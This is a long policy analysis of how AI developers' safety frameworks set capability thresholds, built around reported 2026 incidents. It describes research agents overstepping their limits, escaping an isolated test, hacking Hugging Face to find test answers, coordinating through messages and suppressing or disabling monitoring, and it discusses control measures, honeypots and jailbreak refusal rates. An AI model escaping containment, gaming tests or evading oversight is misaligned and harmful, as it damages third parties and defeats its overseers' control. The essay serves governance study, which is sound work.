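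The Critical line came too late for dangers inside the company, because an unreleased research model had already helped break into Hugging Face in July. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Similar scale doesn't guarantee similar ability, but the comparison suggests that a model can do serious damage without reaching Critical.

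OpenAI had partly foreseen this. In the disputed passage on High cyber capability, it warned about models that could get past sandboxes and monitoring, but it required the matching safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment, not for every test and training run. Moving the Critical threshold would have been one remedy, but requiring more at High would have been simpler.

### Did OpenAI do what the framework required?

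When OpenAI first announced that Astra might be rated Critical, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework actually used the word "halt", but OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra in environments that met the new requirements.

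OpenAI can still argue that it followed the framework's text. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI established only on 1 September that its model had. Until then, the framework required extra safeguards for a model that might reach Critical, and OpenAI provided them. By the time it reached its conclusion, OpenAI had also said that Critical safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using the model to attack hardened systems, and must let the company detect and contain dangerous actions that the model takes on its own.

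On this reading, the framework worked well. It gave OpenAI something specific to test for, and a possible crossing led to burdensome restrictions weeks before anyone had proved that the model had crossed the line. OpenAI also did not invoke its escape clause about rivals in its August or September announcements. To use it, the company would have had to admit publicly that it was lowering its requirements, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

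The less favourable reading is that the framework did little to restrain OpenAI. Astra had its abilities before OpenAI announced them. If it was already Critical in early August, OpenAI kept developing it for more than three weeks before publishing a Critical standard. OpenAI also restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before declaring the threshold met. It then published a short description of the standard in the same post that said Astra was safe to release. The framework required a standard to exist before work resumed, but it let OpenAI write that standard and judge its own compliance in one document.

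OpenAI reported that its safeguards had improved substantially. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built honeypots, tests that tempt a model to break into the systems around it instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of those tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, though a model might also hold back because it recognised the test.

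The refusal rate shows why OpenAI needed other layers of protection. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker makes ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Classifiers and account monitoring would have to catch most of the rest. The framework requires OpenAI to set an "efficacy threshold", or minimum level of performance, for each safeguard. The September post gives results for Astra but no minimums, so readers can't tell what refusal rate would have stopped the release.

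Overall, the Critical line worked better as a warning than as a way to stop work. Because of it, OpenAI looked for a particular ability, restricted work before the evidence was complete and told the public. But it never led to the full halt that a reader of the 2025 table might have expected. OpenAI had said it expected to write the Critical standard before it had a model to apply it to, and it could have avoided much of the ambiguity by doing so.

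### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Bonta's office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

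As part of the case, the attorney general's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports this account and notes that no court has tested the allegations. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has failed to answer detailed questions about those incidents.

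Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new process for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, but the complaint describes its answers to subpoenas as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

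The reported legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition, rather than SB 53. Neither ground depends on whether a model reached High or Critical. Both are standards in Kaplow's sense, so the state can use them to challenge conduct that no threshold covered, but only after it has happened.

The suit could also affect how much companies disclose. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October admission that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Courts need such evidence, and a company shouldn't escape responsibility by confessing. But other developers may conclude that detailed incident reports are legally dangerous, unless the law also punishes companies for failing to disclose incidents.

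### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI's stated reasons in August for rewriting the Preparedness Framework were to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to reflect what future models could do and where they would operate. Axios reported that the company presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to Hugging Face.

The replacement framework was not ready on 28 September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework". The post proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because nobody can yet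 make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since finished the framework.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company handles a model from training to release. A model goes through three stages and can move to the next only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence doesn't meet its requirements.

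During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of separation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. After an escape in September led to another pause, OpenAI added two independent blocking layers. A central control system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output stops automatically if that system fails.

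OpenAI treats the next stage, use by its own staff, as a major increase in risk. The model will be able to reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so it must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI adds further safety evaluations and, for its most capable models, outside testing. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them.

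This approach addresses the main weakness that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. A model is reviewed when OpenAI wants to give it more access, even if nobody has shown that it crossed a capability threshold. Some of the controls also set clearer lines than the old ones. It is much easier to check whether a training system has an internet connection than whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems.

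Under the reviews, OpenAI still judges whether its own evidence is good enough, and a review with no published pass mark can become a formality when a valuable model depends on it. OpenAI's November proposals for the whole industry, as described by InfoCom, would bring back capability limits.

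## Have harms and pauses come without any line being crossed?

Seven weeks before OpenAI first declared a model Critical, its models caused what OpenAI (2026) called "an unprecedented cyber incident". In July 2026, the company was testing how well several models could attack software, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

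From 11 July, AI agents running OpenAI models gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters and copied some private test data to a public page. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Agents later took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

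### Which line should have applied?

OpenAI had rated one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI gave no rating for it in its posts about the breach but described it as even more capable than Sol, so it was presumably at least High. OpenAI later called Astra the first model to reach Critical, so it had not given the prototype that rating.

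Perhaps the breach should have counted as crossing the Critical threshold, under the part of the definition that covers novel attacks in pursuit of a general goal. The agents were trying to solve a test problem, and they worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the answer. However, the threshold describes what "a model" can do, and OpenAI says the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any one of them could alone. Hundreds of copies might therefore cross a line that a single copy would not, and a test that runs each copy separately would miss it. The breach may have crossed a line without anyone detecting it, rather than causing a harm that no line covered.

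OpenAI had several rules that came close to covering the danger.

| Rule in force before July 2026 | What it required | Why it did not prevent the breach |
|---|---|---|
| High, cybersecurity | Protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal deployment | The text leaves open whether a large test counts as deployment |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Safeguards during development | OpenAI had not rated any model Critical |
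| Long-range autonomy (an area for further study) | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked area | OpenAI designed these reports for deployments |
| Loss of control, in the Frontier Governance Framework | Keeping the risk acceptable | Mainly covers released models; most of its levels are "exploratory" |

The last of these dates from May 2026, the month the problems began. Its second level describes a model that does the work of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by someone reading its written reasoning. The agents in July often wrote plainly about what they were doing. OpenAI later found that its monitoring tools were good at spotting it, but nobody had switched them on for this test. The agents could therefore escape with little need to hide, and a level based on how well a model hides would not have covered them.

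Where to put a line also depends on why nobody was watching. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that required monitoring only once OpenAI believed a model was dangerous would probably have failed for the same reason.

The framework may even have added to the danger. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because an attacker might get past the refusals. This is a sensible way to measure the risk from customers, but it means the company runs its most capable models with fewer protections than the public versions have, before it knows what they can do. The framework required much less protection during these tests than it did for release.

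OpenAI could fairly answer that the Preparedness Framework deals with catastrophes, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The breach fell far short of that, and a threshold for catastrophes isn't too narrow just because it excludes a smaller harm. But the Critical threshold's list of dangers includes a model that hacks OpenAI's own infrastructure, and agents gained control of part of that infrastructure. OpenAI also treats the incident as a "warning shot" for a loss of control over AI.

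### What capability thresholds leave out

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found similar break-ins by its own models, according to Axios. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. The closest is its sabotage threshold, which covers what a model might do inside the company. But a break-in during a test would cross that threshold only if it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely.

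California's lawsuit cites 80 losses of control. IBTimes UK explains that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as serious as that attack.

Most of the frameworks' thresholds concern what a model could help somebody do after release, but these incidents came from what models did on their own during training or testing. A capability threshold is a poor way to catch such incidents, because the danger depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. During the breach, some agents recognised that the group was attacking a real company and refused to join in, while others with much the same abilities carried on.

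The task also made a difference, because agents that could not solve a problem honestly, and had no good way to give up, turned to other methods. OpenAI's test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another during the breach.

So did the setting. OpenAI found afterwards that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by more than 100 times when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is a large improvement, though it might not be enough by itself. Suppose that 1 run in 100 leads to an attempted break-out without those protections, and 1 in 10,000 with them. In 5,000 runs, the expected number of attempts drops from 50 to 0.5, but the chance of at least one is still

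1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A developer that runs many thousands of tests would still need monitoring and strong isolation, whatever its model's rating.

### Risks that lost their lines

OpenAI once had a line that came closer to covering these events, because its 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy" as a category. In April 2025, OpenAI kept tracking AI self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive, to a list of areas for further study. Fifteen months later, its agents broke into other companies without anyone directing them.

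The change followed from OpenAI's five criteria for giving a risk full thresholds. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought the threat models for autonomy were not yet mature enough. This is honest about the state of the science, but if developers draw lines only where they can measure well, the risks they understand least will have no lines.

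Critics noticed part of the problem early. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 framework for taking misalignment inside the company much more seriously than the old one. But it called the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate, and objected that only the cybersecurity category would trigger them.

The same revision removed the line for persuasion, which does seem to have trouble meeting the last criterion, since propaganda usually works slowly. Fortune reported at the time that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a similar change to the EU's draft code of practice, which would have made it voluntary to consider whether a model could spread disinformation. It also cited research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The research is evidence that chatbots can persuade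 people, but most people would welcome this use of persuasion, so it doesn't settle whether persuasion belongs among catastrophic risks.

The later entry on harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework has no levels, so neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies how persuasive a model must be before the company has to act. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which need an audience.

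### Stopping without a threshold

Developers also paused some work in 2026 even though no capability threshold required it. Right after the breach, OpenAI barred its frontier models from any run in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet with tools. It then let each kind of work resume once that work met new security requirements. Anthropic suspended some evaluations and training environments that summer.

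In September, a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. According to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this was its second pause in three months, and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. No threshold in the Preparedness Framework required the pause, because the trigger was an escape rather than an ability.

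OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed in its November account of how it manages risk that it had held the model back.

OpenAI shelved a planned release because of how the model behaved in tests, before any customer had used it. This is the best evidence that judgement can work without a line. The pauses are weaker evidence because each followed an escape. But even the shelving came after a summer in which OpenAI had seen models exceed their instructions and harm another company, so it is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a release in June.

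Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. In late May, a team at the company saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed some of the weaknesses and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the messages were.

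Much of this account depends on OpenAI's own investigation. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June fall outside that period.

The alert that exposed the breach came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. This gives a rough idea of how late a decision can be when no line has been set. In the earlier calculation, a fixed line beat judgement when judgement came more than 4.7 months late, or more than three weeks late for the worst catastrophes. The delay here was shorter than the first threshold but longer than the second. However, this is only one case, and the delay seems to have come more from poor communication than from commercial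 pressure.

### A missing line can be added

A supporter of bright lines can reply that all this is a reason to write more of them. OpenAI already had the monitoring tools but had no rule requiring their use in every test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That result may make the system look better than it is, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

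The September escape was a fairer test, since nobody knew about it beforehand. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had already made monitoring compulsory for all training and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule is a bright line because its trigger is a comparison with an existing model and its consequence leaves little to judgement. OpenAI used its discretion when it paused all the most powerful models afterwards, but it could decide quickly because the rule had put the monitoring in place.

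In the same month, OpenAI began a voluntary scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on events from the previous six months. The scheme covers things models have done, so it doesn't require anyone to predict which ability will be dangerous. But it commits the company only to investigate and disclose, not to stop.

If lines are added only after accidents, each accident has to happen first. This was tolerable in July because Hugging Face could contain the damage and OpenAI could learn from it, but it would be a bad way to discover a missing threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one, so rules based on past accidents could still miss the next. The July evidence suggests one kind of rule that needs less foresight. In 2025, OpenAI could not have known how its agents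 would get out or whom they would attack, but it could have required monitoring whenever a capable model had tools and reduced safeguards.

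## Do lines set as numbers hold up better?

OpenAI's monitoring rule covers any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone has to judge which models qualify. A numerical limit would leave less to judge. If a rule applies above a certain amount of computing power, a developer can check its own records to see whether a model is covered. But a fixed number may become outdated as the danger changes. Lawmakers and developers have tried or proposed three kinds of numerical limit: the computing power used in training, scores on tests, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

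### Training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second without pause, would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Union and California use training compute to decide which models their laws cover. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did the same until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

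| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | How the line can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk": the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The Commission can change the number, or name models below it |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | The Commerce Department could redefine it |
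| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | A public report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents; companies with revenue over $500 million also need a safety framework | A state department recommends changes every year from 2027, and the legislature decides |

The executive order's second number was a thousand times lower than its first. Its drafters evidently thought a small biology model could be as worrying as a very large language model, so they didn't treat compute as a measure of danger in itself.

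Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are estimated to be above 10²⁶. Both totals must be higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, it projected about 10 in a more cautious scenario and about 80 in a more aggressive one.

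These are estimates because most developers don't publish their compute. For many models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it was checked against known cases. Epoch couldn't say with confidence whether another 22 models were above or below 10²⁵. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has crossed the line, though a regulator that can see the company's records can apply it exactly.

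Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's list includes Sora and Veo, which generate video and would be little help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by training a smaller model to reason than by making the main training run bigger.

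The institute lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 was below the 10²⁶ line, while Grok-3, an older and less capable model, was at more than four times the line. But the GPT-4.5 figure is rough, and if the true figure is 2.2 times as large, that model was above the line too. California's law would probably still have applied to OpenAI because of its other models, since many of the duties fall on the developer.

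### How far the line drifts

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. Three such years cut the compute needed by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 times. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would therefore take

10²⁵ / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

in 2026, and a line still at 10²⁵ would miss most models that had it.

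Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about 4.6-fold a year, on the trend Epoch AI used for its projections. A line meant to cover only the most advanced models would have to rise at that rate.

| Purpose of the line | Change each year | Where a 2023 line of 10²⁵ belongs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the same ability | Divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Catch only the most advanced models | Multiply by 4.6 | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |

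After three years the two answers differ by a factor of about 2,600. If lawmakers leave the number unchanged, it falls between the two, covering a growing number of harmless models near the line and missing a growing number of efficient ones below it. If they lower it, a regulator could hardly examine every model it covers closely. By May 2025 at least 324 models were already above 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

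A fixed line can still be useful for a while. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that used ten times the threshold amount of compute, which puts it well over the line. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for an equally dangerous model falls tenfold in about 2.1 years, and after that somebody could build one without crossing the line. That developer is also likely to be smaller, with fewer people working on safety.

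### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute lines is that they only have to determine who must do the expensive testing. A company can work out in advance how much compute a training run will use, because it has to arrange for the chips. The EU law relies on this when it requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line. A capability test can't give that much warning, since it needs a model to test.

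A filter also does little damage when it flags a harmless model. The developer of a video generator might have to write some reports and run some tests, which is a much smaller loss than a needless halt. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so a filter should be set low enough to leave a margin for error, though drift gradually shrinks that margin.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar two-step design, but its threshold is based on general capability instead of compute. It is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. These developers need only lightweight tests until their models pass the threshold, then more thorough evaluations.

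Another option is to filter by company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law should cover the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, whatever the details of each model. It points out that a model's characteristics are becoming a weaker guide to its risks, which also depend on the software around it and the compute used to run it. Such a law would have covered GPT-5 without anyone having to estimate its training compute. It might work less well against a small company that used efficient new methods to build something dangerous.

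Anthropic combined the two approaches in a proposal for US regulation in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants the criteria reviewed at least yearly and the compute line eventually replaced with capability thresholds, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time. That change would bring back the testing difficulties that made compute attractive as a measure.

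Legal powers to correct a misplaced compute line involve a similar trade-off, because somebody then has to decide how dangerous a particular model is. The European Commission can change the number without a new Act, and it can use other evidence to designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. A developer above the line can argue that its model poses no such risk. California's officials can only recommend a new definition, and the old number stands until the legislature acts. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even a regulator with the power to update the number would find it easy.

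### A test score as the trigger

A test score should track danger more closely than compute does, but models can soon pass a fixed score. Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour test for its research thresholds worked much like a fixed score, and within a year it was of little use, although Anthropic still judged that its model was below the threshold.

The clearest example of a duty that depends on a score comes from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. xAI (2025) introduced a risk framework with "quantitative thresholds" in August 2025. The December revision, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), made release depend on two numbers. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

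These numbers limit how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. xAI also tested its models' knowledge of virology, weapons and hacking, but it did not make release depend on those scores.

The August framework already had the same two conditions, including the numerical limit on dishonesty. When xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 soon afterward, it said the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that the rule had no exception for intended use. xAI probably wouldn't have needed to cite intended use if the model had met the limit.

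It may well have been right that the poor MASK score didn't matter. Nothing suggests that a coding assistant with such a score brought a catastrophe closer, and a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have met the threshold. The same post calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and says that meeting them is little evidence of safety.

The limit on restricted questions makes more sense, but according to AI Lab Watch, the rule doesn't specify whether it applies when users try to jailbreak the model. The share of questions a model answers also depends on which questions are in the set. If a model answers 10 out of 100 difficult restricted questions, its rate is 10% and it fails. If the company then adds 150 crude questions that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 10 out of 250, or 4%, and the same model passes.

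The test setting changes the result even more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reported that the model complied with at most 2% of harmful requests in chat, including under jailbreak attacks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools, the rate was 30%. Under a limit of 1 in 20, the model would pass the first test and fail the second badly. xAI had written its limit for questions and answers, but models were increasingly acting on their own.

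The number also left unclear what xAI had to do. The non-profit Future of Life Institute, which grades AI developers on safety, criticised xAI's framework in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) for not specifying how a breach of its thresholds would lead to safeguards. The framework made the scores conditions for release, but a company that missed one could apparently try again or find a reason to release the model anyway.

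The two numbers lasted about ten months. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer states either. It refers to risk tiers and thresholds, but the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The change may have made xAI's decisions better, since MASK was a poor guide to catastrophe, but outsiders can no longer point to a score and say that the company should have held a model back. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller frameworks from xAI and four other leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

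### Perplexity

The newest proposal for a numerical line uses a measure that developers already track while they train a model. Language models work by predicting the next token in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n].

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. If it gives the right token a probability of 1/2 one time and 1/8 the next, its perplexity over the two is 4. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give 1.

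Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on this measure in OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, with further limits to follow. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

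He also published OpenAI's own scores since GPT-3.5 as log-perplexity, which is the logarithm of the number above. The table shows some of them converted back to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
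| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | New "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in a post for OpenAI on 30 November. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said developers should use it alongside other evaluations as part of shared safety standards. They would make passing the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

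A perplexity line has an advantage over a compute line because it doesn't drift when algorithms become more efficient. If a better algorithm gives the same predictions with a third of the compute, the compute total falls but the perplexity stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A developer can also measure perplexity before training the model to reason or use tools, and so before the model is at its most dangerous.

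### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. The most serious for a safety line is that perplexity misses progress made after the main training run. Reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that the scores on OpenAI's own graph hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit placed just below GPT-4's score might have allowed GPT-5, despite its three-hour time horizon.

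The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. That fits Pachocki's view that better prediction brings new abilities. But OpenAI was improving many other things at the same time, and Mowshowitz questions how much of the jump in mathematics is due to perplexity. He also reports Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI has admitted that its test set is small.

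Another weakness is that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, because laboratories train and test on different data and cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of the negative logarithms) of 200. If one developer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, the models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it comes entirely from how the text was cut. Dividing by characters or bytes instead of tokens would remove it, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting scores per byte.

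Microsoft has already made one direct comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, in the same range as the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are comparable because the two companies split text the same way. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case.

The test set is a snapshot of OpenAI's private code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so few others could repeat the exercise, and outsiders can't check the scores that OpenAI published. Keeping the code private helps prevent models from seeing it in training, which would make them look better than they are. Under a limit, however, a company near the line would want its model to look worse, and it could train the model on less code to raise its perplexity on the test. In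 a footnote, Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach, either. It can't be zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error that can still be removed if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so it is hard to judge how far apart successive limits should be without knowing the floor.

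The exact number also doesn't remove the need for foresight. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He hasn't proposed that range, or any other figure, as a limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman, who left enforcement open, don't specify where the first limit should be either. Perplexity has no trigger or settled consequence yet, so it is too early to count it as a bright line.

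### What a number buys

A number is most useful when someone other than the developer applies it. A regulator can check from records whether a training run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company has no phrase like "significantly help" to interpret in its favor. xAI had exact numbers too, but it judged its own results, so it could decide that one of them didn't count. A number makes such a decision easier to spot, provided the company publishes the score.

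The drawback is that somebody has to keep moving the line as the technology changes. Lawmakers can at least estimate how fast a compute line goes out of date. With benchmark scores and perplexity, they would learn what a given number means mainly by watching what models do once they reach it. That is tolerable if crossing the line only obliges a developer to run more tests. It would be a weak basis for stopping development, because a model could reach the number well after becoming dangerous, or while it was still nowhere near dangerous.

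## Can commitments be designed to survive a misplaced line?

A developer that expects to misplace some of its lines can try to write commitments that still do some good when that happens. But anything that lets a company correct an honest mistake may also let it drop a promise that has become burdensome. Most designs that developers have tried handle one of these problems better than the other.

### Safety margins

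The simplest design is a test that triggers before a model is dangerous. Karnofsky's buffer and Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations both work this way. The margin between the trigger and the danger has to cover how much a model might improve before the next test, plus any ability the testers missed.

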